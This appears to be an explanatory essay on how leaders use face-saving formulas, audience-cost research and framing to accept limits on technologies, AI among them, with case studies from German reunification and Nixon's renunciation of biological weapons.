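# Face-saving formulas for technology restraint: how leaders accept limits without appearing to back down

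## Why reversing a public promise costs a leader, and what a face-saving formula does

A face-saving formula is a wording or an arrangement that lets a leader accept a limit without appearing to give in. Diplomats use such formulas in arms control and nonproliferation. Leaders need them most when they have made a prestige pledge, a public promise that the country will lead, or rank among the leaders, in some technology. Restraint (a decision not to build, test or train something the state could otherwise pursue) then looks like a retreat from the promise, and domestic rivals will describe it that way. Governments that have promised supremacy in artificial intelligence would face the same difficulty if they agreed to limits on it.

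*Level II Negotiations* (Sebenius 2012), a Harvard Business School working paper, opens with a New York police case. A young man with a loaded shotgun had barricaded himself in a Spanish Harlem tenement while 300 to 400 people stood outside. He had violated parole but had not murdered anyone. He told the police negotiator, Dominick Misino, that he wanted to surrender but could not because he would look weak. Misino promised that if the man let himself be handcuffed, he would make it look as if the police had needed force. The man put down his gun and cooperated until they reached the street, where he screamed and made trouble, as agreed. The crowd chanted his name, and once the police car was two blocks away, he thanked Misino.

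The police conceded nothing of substance, since the man would have gone into custody anyway. The show changed only how the crowd saw his surrender. The case is a slightly oversimplified guide to diplomacy because it relied on a deception that had to last only a few minutes, before a crowd that could not check it. An international agreement has to hold for years while critics look for flaws in it.

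### Face and audience costs

The young man stood to lose what sociologists call face. Erving Goffman (1967), in *Interaction Ritual*, defined it as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" by the line that others assume he has taken. A line is the pattern of words and acts through which a person shows how he sees the situation and himself. Once he has taken a line, he is more or less stuck with it, because other people have based their responses on it. His face is also "only on loan to him from society", which will withdraw it if he does not live up to it. Goffman called a person "in wrong face" when something comes out about him that nobody can fit into his line. A president who promised to lead the world in a technology and then signs a limit on it runs that risk, unless someone can show that the limit fits the promise. Goffman also borrowed a Chinese usage, "to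 give face", for what Misino did, which was to arrange for another person to take a better line than he could have managed alone.

Goffman was writing about people in one another's presence, and Ho (1976) pointed out that face in Goffman's sense seems to cover only the respect a person expects in one encounter. Heads of government carry their standing from one encounter to the next, so Ho's own account, in *On the Concept of Face*, suits them better. In that account, people lose face when they, or others close to them, fail to meet the essential requirements of the position they hold. Ho also noted that nobody is obliged to gain face, but losing it damages a person's ability to function in society. If that holds for politicians, a formula only has to keep a leader from appearing to have failed at the job, not make him look triumphant. For leaders and states, then, face is the standing they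 claim in public and can lose by visibly yielding.

James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation proceeds. In the model, these costs let each leader learn whether the adversary would really prefer war to a settlement. If face-saving formulas could always cancel the cost of a reversal, leaders' public commitments would convey very little, including commitments to keep a limit.

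The theory fits prestige pledges only in part. In a 2013 essay quoted in Wikipedia's *Audience cost*, Fearon described the idea more loosely, to include implicit threats as well as explicit ones, but it still concerns a leader who fails to follow through in a dispute with an opponent. A threat is directed at an adversary and specifies an act, so everyone can see whether the leader carried it out. It is harder to show that a leader has broken a promise to make the country the world's leading power in some technology, because the promise involves no opponent, often has no deadline, and specifies no act whose absence would prove it broken. Signing a limit therefore probably does a leader less political damage than abandoning a threat, since political rivals must first persuade the public that signing is a reversal at all, which leaves room for a face-saving formula. But such a vague pledge also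 never lapses, so a rival can accuse the leader of breaking it years later if the country has fallen behind.

The term "audience cost" can describe the support a leader loses at home by breaking any public commitment. There is some evidence that the penalty applies to more than threats. According to *Threats vs Promises*, PoliSciData's summary of one survey experiment, presidents also lose support when they promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. But *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* notes that researchers still dispute whether leaders lose support in this way at all, and how anyone could tell.

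Scholars also disagree about why an audience would punish a reversal. Fearon argues that a leader who makes a threat "engages the national honor", and that backing down compromises it. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), published in Duck of Minerva, describes research with Nicholas Sambanis which suggests that audiences care more about whether the leader seems capable than about how he manages the nation's reputation. If honor is what matters, a formula should show that the country has kept its rank. But if audiences are judging competence, the leader needs a good reason for having changed course, and praising the nation's greatness does not provide one.

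People other than voters can also punish a leader for backing down. In *Autocratic Audience Costs*, the penalty depends partly on whether domestic political groups can and will coordinate to punish the leader, and whether they view backing down negatively. A politburo or an officer corps can meet both conditions.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) gave the standard account of a leader caught between a foreign counterpart and a domestic audience. He called this situation a two-level game. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other. At Level II, each must win ratification at home, by which Putnam meant any decision process, formal or informal, needed to endorse or carry out the deal. Ratification may be a vote in the US Senate, while in Japan in 1930 it included a special role for the military in approving the London Naval Treaty.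 Putnam called the set of all Level I agreements that would pass at Level II a "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. A leader who signs an agreement outside his own win-set and then cannot deliver it commits what Putnam called involuntary defection.

Those who ratify an agreement compare it with having no agreement, not with an ideal one. The less harm they expect from having no agreement, the smaller the win-set, which is the range of agreements they would ratify. A leader who has spent years saying that the country is winning a technology race has also been telling the public that it can do without a deal. Putnam also noted that negotiators often rally their constituents to show firmness abroad, for example by talking of a "missile gap". This can change attitudes irreversibly and make a compromise harder to ratify later.

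A small win-set is also an advantage in bargaining. A negotiator who says he would gladly accept a deal but could never get it approved at home may get better terms, so leaders have a reason to exaggerate how much face they would lose. The other side has trouble checking such claims. Putnam cites case studies by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that decision makers only occasionally tried to assess an opponent's internal politics and did poorly when they tried.

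Putnam's main case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, shows how far a leader's public stance can differ from his private one. Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of national product, and Jimmy Carter agreed to remove controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Schmidt privately favored the stimulus but acted reluctant in public to the end. Putnam allowed that players will tolerate some difference in rhetoric between the international and domestic negotiations, "but in the end either energy prices rise or they don't."

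### What counts as a face-saving formula

A face-saving formula makes accepting a limit less politically damaging for a leader while leaving the limit in place. The 1990 talks on German reunification provide a nearly pure example. The KGB, the Politburo, conservative politicians and much of the military thought Mikhail Gorbachev was conceding far too much by letting a united Germany belong to NATO. The United States had already planned a number of security, political and economic steps. Secretary of State James Baker packaged them as the "nine assurances" so that Gorbachev would have, in Baker's words, "a domestic explanation". The packaging did not reduce the Soviet concession or, by Baker's account, add to the American offer.

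Unlike a face-saving formula, a side payment adds a benefit. To get the Panama Canal Treaty through the Senate, the Carter White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects. One way to tell the two devices apart is to ask whether what is offered would still have value if nobody were watching. The public works would, but the label "nine assurances" would not. Some arrangements both save face and add a benefit. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy personally pledged to Nikita Khrushchev that the United States would not invade Cuba. William Ury, a negotiation scholar whom Sebenius quotes, says that the promise was easy because Kennedy had no intention of invading, and that it let Khrushchev announce that he had safeguarded the Cuban revolution. But to the extent that Khrushchev really feared an invasion, the pledge also gave him something of value.

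A loophole makes a limit easier to sign by weakening it. If a test ban exempted any explosion that the testing state chose to call peaceful, leaders could easily defend the ban at home because they would have given up very little. Loopholes are hard to tell apart from face-saving formulas when diplomats use constructive ambiguity, meaning wording left open on purpose so that each side can describe it differently at home. A reasonable rule is that ambiguity is part of the formula if it concerns why a state accepted the limit or who moved first, and a loophole if it concerns what the state may no longer do.

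A lie tells the home audience something false about the deal or how it was reached, as Misino's staged arrest did. A labor negotiator described another such lie to Sebenius. Union and management knew from the start which terms were feasible, but they shut themselves in a room until the small hours, ate and drank well, and shouted from time to time so that the members outside would believe they were fighting hard. Such tricks depend on secrecy, and Sebenius warns that "acoustic separation", telling contradictory things to different publics, often fails now that each side reads the other's media. After a session on the Geneva Accord, an unofficial Israeli-Palestinian peace plan, the press quoted an Israeli participant as saying that the Palestinians had given up the right of return. Denials followed almost at once, and the plan's prospects suffered.

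Sebenius advises each side to work on the other side's domestic problem as well as its own. Following Ury, he suggests drafting the "acceptance speech" that the other leader will have to give. The drafter lists the constituencies and what they want, picks the themes most likely to persuade them, writes down the worst questions ("What exactly did you give up and why?") and prepares the answers. If the drafter can't produce a credible speech, the deal is probably not feasible.

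Baker's team did something close to this in 1990. It drafted a NATO declaration that presented the alliance as adapting to a new world and, at twenty-two paragraphs, was short enough to be well received in Moscow. Baker sent the draft ahead to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who used it to pre-empt his opponents around the Party Congress. Shevardnadze later told Baker that without the declaration the decisions on Germany would have been very difficult. President George H. W. Bush also refused to gloat over the fall of the Berlin Wall, and drew criticism at home for it.

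This is good evidence that wording can matter, but it comes largely from Baker and his aides, who had good reason to think well of their own work. One of those aides, Dennis Ross, also stresses that the United States took parallel steps to convince Moscow that blocking reunification would be futile. The formula helped leaders who already had little to gain by refusing.

### A simple model

How much a formula can achieve depends on the rest of the bargain. The following model is the author's own, with invented numbers, and is only an illustration. A leader signs if

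B − L − A(1 − r) > 0

where B is the benefit of the agreement as the leader sees it, L is the material loss from accepting the limit, A is the audience cost, and r is the share of that cost which the formula removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose an agreement has a benefit (B) of 10, a material loss (L) of 6 and an audience cost (A) of 8. Without a formula, the net benefit is 10 − 6 − 8 = −4, so the leader refuses even though the benefit exceeds the material loss. A formula that removes 60 percent of the audience cost (r = 0.6) leaves 3.2 of it, which raises the net benefit to 0.8, barely enough for the leader to sign. If the formula relies on vague wording that makes the other side's obligations harder to enforce, and B falls by 2 as a result, the net benefit drops to −1.2 and the leader refuses again.

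Rearranging the inequality shows that a formula works only if r exceeds 1 − (B − L)/A. That threshold is 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 after the vague wording has cut B to 8. If B is below L, no formula is enough, because the leader would be worse off for signing even if the formula removed the whole audience cost. The leader would then need a larger benefit or a smaller loss, which would have to come from a side payment or a different agreement.

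The model also shows what is wrong with the substitutes. A loophole lowers L for the state that uses it and lowers B for everyone who was relying on that state's restraint. A lie can push r close to 1 on the day of signing, but if it comes out, the penalty for reversing the promise returns, and the deception probably adds to it. The numbers should not be taken seriously, because nobody can observe r directly and A is partly what the leader claims it is. There are also at least two leaders, each with an inequality to satisfy, and a phrase that raises r in one capital may lower it in another.

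### Four tests

A formula worth having should pass four tests.

1. The home audience accepts it. The audience that counts is whichever group can punish the leader or block the deal. For Shevardnadze in 1990 that meant the Party Congress, and general popularity would not have saved him there.

2. The limit stays real and checkable. Outsiders must be able to tell whether the state is keeping to it, whatever its leader says at home. Carter's promise at Bonn had a date, so anyone could see that he later chose a gradual decontrol, which brought American oil prices up to world levels only by October 1981, after the presidential election. Putnam still counts the pledge as fulfilled.

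3. The other side can live with the same words. Each government will read what the other tells its public, as the participants in the Geneva Accord learned. A description that one leader needs and the other must deny will not last.

4. It survives a change of government. Support that rests on one leader's standing leaves office with that leader, and a personal pledge such as Kennedy's does not by its form bind a successor. The successor may also have won power by attacking the agreement, in which case the formula has to give someone who never wanted the limit a reason to keep it.

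## Which explanations reduce the cost of reversal: the survey experiments

Real crises are poor evidence on audience costs because leaders choose which commitments to make in public and tend to avoid those they might have to abandon. Political scientists have therefore turned to survey experiments. They write several versions of a short story about a crisis, randomly assign one to each respondent, and compare how many people approve of the leader in each version. Because the assignment is random, a gap in approval should come from the difference between the stories.

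In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) presented what he called the first direct evidence of audience costs. Respondents read one of two versions of a story in which a foreign country invades its neighbor. In one, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In the other, the president threatened to send troops and then sent none. The United States does nothing in either version, so Tomz could attribute the gap in approval to the empty threat. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which built on his design, puts the gap at 16 percentage points. Tomz also varied the regime type, motive, power and interests in the story. He found a penalty across a wide range of conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating. When asked why they disapproved, 72 percent said that the president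 had said one thing and done another. That share falls to 61 percent without the people who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation.

The 16 points may not all be a penalty for inconsistency. The president who backed down had made a threat and the president who stayed out had not, so some respondents may have disliked the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, distinguish punishment for inconsistency from punishment for threatening force in the first place, which they call a belligerence cost. Hawks are more likely to object to the retreat, while doves are more likely to object to the threat. An explanation for the change of course therefore does little to placate doves who wanted the leader to retreat all along. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) argues that the stories in earlier experiments combined separate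 mechanisms, and it questions whether they support the theory that voters punish empty threats for tarnishing the nation's honor.

### New information

Levy and colleagues tested how a leader's explanation for a reversal affects the public's reaction. In the summer of 2014 they surveyed 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The sample was younger and better educated than American adults overall: 86 percent were under 44, compared with 44 percent of adults, and 47 percent had finished college, compared with 30 percent. The researchers kept the invasion story and added a president who promises to stay out and then sends troops. They call this "backing in" and the abandoned threat "backing out". Between 365 and 378 people read each of the six versions.

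| What the president first said | What the president then did | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops (backing in) | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent none (backing out) | 29% |
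| The US would send troops if the attack continued | Sent none, citing new information | 65% |

Levy and colleagues measured the penalty by comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Backing out drew 29 percent approval, 22 points less than staying out from the start (51 percent). Backing in drew 12 points less than threatening force and using it (53 percent). Belligerence doesn't seem to have lowered approval much on average in this sample, since the two consistent presidents did about equally well, but opposite reactions from hawks and doves could have canceled each other out.

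Respondents who read about backing out learned that the president had received new information suggesting that involvement was not in the US interest, and that military experts agreed the country should stay out. Respondents who read about backing in learned the opposite. With this explanation, the president who backed out did 14 points better than one who had never made a threat. The president who backed in did 2 points worse than one who had kept his word, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

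If approval is a rough measure of the audience cost, the share of that cost that the explanation removed (r in the first section's model) was about 0.8 for backing in, where the explanation recovered 10 of the 12 points lost. For backing out, r was well above 1, because the explanation raised approval by 36 points and the penalty was 22.

An r above 1 is suspect here because the two groups had different information. Respondents who read about the justified retreat were told that military experts opposed intervention, while those who read about staying out from the start were not. Part of the 14-point gain is probably approval of a policy that experts had endorsed, and would have appeared even without a threat. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same information. Levy and colleagues took the treatment from an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, *When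 Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), which found a smaller gain. By Levy and colleagues' account, 33 percent in that experiment approved of a president who never entered the conflict, and 39 percent approved of one who threatened and then backed down after new information. The difference was not statistically significant. Together, the experiments seem to show that new information can cancel most of the penalty for backing down, but not that it makes backing down more popular than staying out.

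Because the treatment combined new intelligence with expert agreement, Levy and colleagues ran a follow-up survey that tested them separately. Each reduced the political damage from reversing, new intelligence slightly more than expert agreement. Expert agreement may therefore help somewhat when a leader has no other new argument.

They also asked respondents for their views of the president. After an unexplained retreat from a threat, the share who called the president incompetent and the share who thought the US reputation had suffered were each more than 30 percentage points higher than when the president had stayed out. New information shrank both effects considerably. The researchers treat these answers as preliminary, since respondents may not distinguish competence from reputation as scholars do. But the answers fit the view, described in the first section, that audiences judge whether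 a leader is capable. Levendusky and Horowitz also found that competence was a prominent factor in the decision to punish.

For a leader who has promised supremacy in a technology, the equivalent would be a discovery made after the promise, such as a serious accident or a test result that alarmed the government's own scientists. But if rivals can show that the leader knew of the danger when he made the promise, the explanation becomes evidence of bad judgment.

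### The national interest, substitutes and national identity

A leader who has no new facts to cite can still say that backing down is in the national interest. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested this justification in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, using an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition. They varied whether the empty threat came from Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "the President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Both Trump and Obama could reduce this punishment by saying that the retreat was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

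The result suggests that a formula can win acceptance at home even among people who did not vote for the leader. The other side also has little reason to object to the phrase, since it leaves out who yielded. The phrase works less well when the government changes, because a successor can just as easily say that leaving the agreement is in the national interest, and voters have no fact against which to check either statement. Evers and colleagues ran the survey before Trump took office, when he had no record of reversals as president. Respondents might have been less patient if he had already given such explanations many times.

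Leaders can also replace the abandoned policy with a milder one. Lin-Greenberg's *Backing up, not backing down* (2019) notes that most research compares carrying out a threat with doing nothing after making one, whereas leaders often do something in between, such as imposing sanctions after threatening force. It presents such substitution as a way to mitigate audience costs. The leader can point to the substitute, which makes it harder for critics to call him passive.

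Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. Many analysts believe that public opinion pushes Chinese leaders toward coercion in territorial disputes and leaves them little room to retreat once a crisis has begun. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested how leaders might regain that room, using a 2015 survey experiment in China about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. Four approaches seemed to soften the public's demand for force. The leader could threaten economic sanctions instead, a substitute of the kind just described. He could also invoke China's identity as a peaceful nation, stress the economic cost of war, or accept mediation by the United Nations, a form of political cover that a later section discusses.

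The appeal to a peaceful identity comes closest to what Goffman meant by keeping to a line. The leader claims that the country has always stood for restraint, so there is no reversal to explain. This probably works only where the public already sees itself in roughly that way. A government that had spent years describing a technology as a race would have to appeal to another part of the national self-image.

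### What the other side can do

Quek and Johnston also found that US military threats may backfire by making the Chinese public more hostile and making it harder for leaders to back down. Foreign pressure makes holding out riskier, which gives a leader a practical reason to give way, but it also makes giving way look like obedience to a foreigner.

Pressure does not always have that effect. *Untying Hands*, an experimental study of how one state can make it easier for an opponent to concede, reports that counterthreats, reassurance and appeals to shared norms can reduce public disapproval of backing down and the perceived damage to the country's reputation. The counterthreats came from the opponent in a dispute between two states, while the threats in the Chinese study came from a third country. That may explain the difference, but so might the wording or the history between the countries.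 Reassurance is the safer choice for a government that wants an agreement. George H. W. Bush offered Gorbachev roughly this when he declined to gloat over the fall of the Berlin Wall.

A University of Hong Kong web page, HKU's *Faculty members*, summarizes parallel survey experiments in China and the United States on the security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures alarm the other. The researchers concluded that scholars had overstated the benefits of perspective-taking, or seeing a dispute from the rival's point of view, and that it can backfire when people feel that their identity or goals are under threat. A leader who defends a limit by explaining the other country's fears could therefore lose support. The same page lists a "mirror experiment," published in 2024, on the costs of backing down in a real conflict. Experiments on both sides of a dispute are the natural way to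 check whether two governments can accept the same wording, because a phrase that reassures one public may provoke the other.

### Promises that are not threats

Most of these experiments concern threats, but a prestige pledge is a promise. The backing-in half of Levy and colleagues' study comes closest to testing a broken promise. They had in mind presidents such as Abraham Lincoln and Woodrow Wilson. Lincoln said in his first inaugural address in 1861 that there would be no invasion of the Southern states. After the attack on Fort Sumter, he wrote to a Maryland congressman that he had no purpose to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion". By the end of June he was holding war councils to authorize an attack at Manassas Junction, in Virginia. Wilson campaigned on keeping the United States out of the First World War and then led the country into it.

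The 12-point penalty for backing in was about half the penalty for backing out, and it may not be robust. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in July and August 2021. Backing out still reduced support for the president, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out than of one who had been consistent. The paper, which had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, suggests that scholars may have overrated inconsistency as a cause of audience costs, or that the penalty may depend on the period and the context. The United States was withdrawing from Afghanistan at the time of the survey, which may have made a president who sent troops to resist an invasion look better than usual by comparison.

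Levy and colleagues had already suggested that a president might lose less public approval for breaking a promise than for breaking a threat, because a promise is vaguer. The promise to stay out in their experiment had no stated conditions, and they suspect that respondents took it to apply only "at this time". Respondents may also have come up with an excuse for the president themselves. Among people who received no explanation, those who read about backing in were 8 points more likely than those who read about backing out to assume that the president had acted on new information.

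The experiments do not quite show that a leader would face only a small penalty for modifying a pledge to lead the world in some technology, though that would be expected if vagueness protects leaders. They changed both the type of commitment and the direction of the reversal. The leader either makes a threat and then does less than he said (backing out) or makes a promise and then does more (backing in). None of the experiments tested a leader who makes a promise and then does less, which is what accepting a limit on a technology involves. If the penalty depends on whether the leader made a threat or a promise, the penalty for accepting a limit should be close to the 12 points for backing in, or to the zero found in 2021. If audiences mainly dislike seeing their country do less than its leader said it would, the penalty could be closer to the 22 points for backing out.

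Backing in is a better guide to what happens when a government that has promised restraint later considers breaking the promise. In the 2014 experiment, a president who cited new information could abandon a promise of restraint without a measurable loss of approval, and in 2021 he could do so without citing any. An explanation that helps one leader accept a limit can therefore also help a later leader abandon it. Voters did notice the broken promise in 2014. The share who thought other countries would be less likely to believe future US promises rose by more than 30 points, but many of these voters evidently approved of the president anyway. A signed agreement is more explicit than a remark about staying out of a war, so breaking one may reduce approval more. Even so, it would be unwise to count on public anger to hold a government to a limit, which makes outside verification more important.

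### When the public prefers the reversal

People who dislike a policy may welcome its abandonment even if the leader looks inconsistent. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) uses an experiment on international agreements to test whether audiences care more about a leader's consistency or about the policy itself. If they care mostly about the policy, a formula that only explains the change of mind doesn't address their main objection.

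*Trade Rage*, a survey experiment on tariffs rather than military affairs, found that Americans punished a president for threatening tariffs but generally supported backing down. Respondents read about a country with which the United States has a trade deficit, which was China, Canada or left unnamed. The president was a Democrat, a Republican or of no stated party, and either kept the status quo, threatened tariffs and backed down, or threatened tariffs and imposed them. The study was motivated by Trump's conduct in the 2018–19 trade dispute. On December 1, 2018, he announced that a pending tariff increase would wait until at least early March, and by February 25, 2019, he had extended the delay with no end date.

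Tariffs visibly raise prices for consumers, so people have a reason to be glad when a leader doesn't carry out a tariff threat. Limits on a technology may resemble tariffs or wars in this respect, depending on what the public thinks of the technology. If many people fear it, a leader who slows it down may not have to explain much. But if they mostly associate it with jobs or national strength, the limit itself will be unpopular. In the simple model, the leader then faces a larger political loss whether or not he made a pledge, and an excuse for breaking the pledge would not reduce that loss.

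### The dispute over real crises

Audience costs that appear in surveys may have little effect on leaders' actual decisions. The works Levy and colleagues cite from the debate over whether these costs exist include Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's (2011) article on empty threats, subtitled *A Penny, Not a Pound*, and Marc Trachtenberg's (2012) historical analysis. The skeptics, who study actual crises, report finding no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They also argue that people care about national honor largely regardless of whether the leader made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments threatened by democracies also do not seem to perceive the domestic penalty that is supposed to make those threats believable.

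The usual reply is that selection hides these costs. Leaders are less likely to make a threat if they expect to be punished heavily for abandoning it, so large audience costs will rarely show up in the historical record even if they are real. Levy and colleagues credit this point to Kenneth Schultz, and it is the main reason for running experiments. The argument is sound, but it shows only that an absence of punished leaders cannot settle whether audience costs are large.

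Selection probably works differently for technology pledges. A leader who promises greatness in a new industry gets applause immediately and, unlike one who threatens war, has little reason to consider whether he will have to back down years later. Fear of the political damage is therefore less likely to have kept him from making the pledge. But selection does occur when leaders decide whether to sign a limit, because those who would suffer most will refuse. Historical cases of leaders who accepted limits and survived politically will then make accepting one look safer than it is.

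The skeptics' point about national honor is harder to answer, and it matters more for formulas. If the public cares about the country's standing whatever the leader has said, a president who never mentioned the technology could be punished as heavily for falling behind as one who made it the center of his campaign. A successful formula would then have to persuade people that the country is not falling behind. Of the explanations tested so far, only the appeal to national identity is meant to do anything similar.

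Partisan loyalty may further reduce the political penalty for backing down when both the leader and the reversal are real. Evers and colleagues cite a 2017 *Washington Post* article by Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald whose headline said that Trump's supporters did not care about his policy reversals on Syria. This seems to conflict with Evers and colleagues' own finding that Republicans punished Trump for a hypothetical reversal.

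### Applying the results to a technology pledge

New information is the explanation most likely to carry over to technology restraint, because nothing about it is specific to war. People generally accept that a sensible leader responds to new facts. In the experiments, though, the researchers supplied the new facts, and nobody in the story disputed them. A real opposition would say the warning was exaggerated or encouraged by foreign rivals. The measured effects are therefore more likely to be upper limits than averages. Evidence that an opponent can't easily dismiss, such as findings from a body that both parties have trusted before, would probably keep more of its effect than a statement by the leader's own advisers.

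The experiments also cover a much shorter time than a real technology pledge. A respondent reads about a threat and its abandonment and gives an opinion within minutes. Levy and colleagues deliberately did not tell respondents what happened next, so they could not judge whether the president's choice had turned out well. A technology pledge may be years old when the leader signs a limit. By then he may have repeated it dozens of times and spent public money on it, and firms and regions may depend on it. The public may remember his original words less clearly, which should help him, but the people who benefit from the pledge will remember it and will keep watching whether other countries comply with the limit.

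The respondents were ordinary members of the public, but the group that can block an agreement is often small, such as a legislature, a military command or the senior ranks of a ruling party. Levy and colleagues call for research on the beliefs of political leaders and on publics outside the United States. Officials would know better than survey respondents whether the "new information" was really new. They may also care about budgets and institutional standing, which an appeal to the national interest doesn't protect.

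None of these experiments covered an arms-control limit or a limit on artificial intelligence, but one that did would not be difficult to design. One group would read about a leader who had promised that the country would lead the world in AI, and another about a leader who had not. Within each group, some people would read that the leader signed a limit on training more powerful systems, and others that the leader refused. Comparing how signing changes approval in the two groups would separate the public's reaction to the broken pledge from its view of the limit itself. Further versions could add an explanation, and then an opponent who attacks it. Running the same survey in the United States and China would show whether an explanation that works in one country damages the agreement in the other.

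## Presenting restraint as leadership

To persuade people that their country is not falling behind, a leader can change what countries are ranked on. He says the country is still competing for first place, but that first place now goes to whoever has the strength to hold back. The appeal to China's peaceful identity that Quek and Johnston tested in their survey experiment closely resembles this claim.

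Presenting restraint as leadership works only if some audience ranks the country higher for accepting the limit, and people at home care what that audience thinks. In Goffman's account, face is on loan from society, so a government cannot give it to itself. Praise alone is not enough, because any government can call its own concession noble, and the other side can add compliments without giving anything up.

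### Nixon and biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, confine its research to defense and plan the disposal of its stocks. In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he spoke of "major initiatives in the disarmament field" and said the review behind them was the first thorough one at the presidential level. He suggested that the remaining research, on immunization, could benefit the whole world. He closed with the hope that "the examples that we set today" would contribute to peace.

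Britain moved before the United States, presenting a draft convention against biological warfare in August, and Nixon acknowledged that Canada already supported it. Moscow had its own proposals before the United Nations, which Secretary of State William Rogers discussed with the Soviet foreign minister, according to the Office of the Historian's document list, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon nevertheless expressed his support for the British draft as a hope that other nations would "follow suit". He could fairly claim, though, that the United States was giving up an existing arsenal without waiting for a treaty. Britain could still take credit for the draft and Moscow for its own proposals, so neither needed to deny the American claim. In this respect the wording passes the third test, that the other side can accept the same words.

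Nixon also issued a written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, in which he called the decisions "an initiative toward peace". He addressed hawks' likely concern by promising that the decisions would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy who ignored "these rational restraints", because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programs.

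Most of his government thought the military loss was small. The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, condensed the review for a meeting on October 30. It described biological agents as unreliable and hard to control, and said the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". Retaliating in kind would take too long, since the victim would first have to detect the attack, then deliver its own agents and wait for the target population to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war the weapons would probably be redundant.

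The staff laid out four options, from a full arsenal to research for defense only. They judged the political damage from a full arsenal "unacceptable" and the damage from the two intermediate options great. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended defensive research only, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

Nixon's secret order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), kept chemical weapons for retaliation. The renunciation did not cover herbicides or riot control agents such as tear gas, which American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon also told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to speak separately of a "Chemical Warfare Program" and a "Biological Research Program". The new terms helped him take full credit for ending the biological weapons program while the chemical program continued.

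Nixon wanted credit for renouncing biological weapons. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes the administration's urgent need to answer public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, urged extensive publicity for any renunciation to overcome public skepticism. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this because he lacked the confidence of the people and of world leaders.

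### Did the example bring others along?

On paper, other countries also gave up biological weapons after the United States did. In 1972 the United States and more than 100 other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned possessing them and allowed only defensive research. The American decision must have helped, although Britain wrote the draft and some of those countries would probably have signed anyway.

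The Soviet Union is the harder test because it was the rival whose behavior mattered most, and it copied the American language of restraint while doing the opposite. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* recounts that President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted after the Cold War that the Soviet Union had kept up its offensive program throughout. In 1979 anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk, in what Wampler calls the deadliest accident in any biological warfare program of the Cold War.

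Moscow also suspected, with some reason, that the Americans were cheating. Nixon's order allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents when defense required it, and an outsider would struggle to tell such work from weapons development. In 1975 a congressional investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stockpile in violation of Nixon's ban, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped motivate the Soviet program. They may have helped sustain it, but they came too late to explain why Moscow didn't stop in 1972.

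Nixon's formula therefore did well with the public but badly on the second test, that the limit be real and checkable. A leader who presents a limit as his own country's example doesn't have to show that other countries are complying, which makes the limit easy to announce but gives him little reason to insist on inspections. The United States could accept a limit without inspections because its officials thought the weapons nearly useless. The same approach would be dangerous for a technology that could give a cheating rival a decisive advantage.

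### Kazakhstan's reputation

Nursultan Nazarbayev closed the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site on August 29, 1991, while Kazakhstan was still a Soviet republic. The Soviet military had begun testing there on the same date in 1949 and carried out 456 tests, by Kassenova's (2011) count. Nazarbayev's decree, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Kazakhstan Closes Nuclear Testing Range*, gave two reasons: Kazakhstan "has fulfilled its duty" in creating the arsenal that gave the Soviet Union parity with the United States, and the Kazakh public wanted the site closed. Neither reason concerned world leadership, but the first still saved face, since nobody could accuse the republic of shirking work it had finished.

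The closure gave up little. Public pressure had already stopped the tests for two years, and the Soviet government had named Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, as its main test site. Much of that pressure came from the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, led by Olzhas Suleimenov. The movement prevented 11 of the 18 explosions planned for 1989, according to Kazinform's *August 29 is The International Day against Nuclear Tests*. Nazarbayev turned a popular demand that had largely succeeded into an official state decision.

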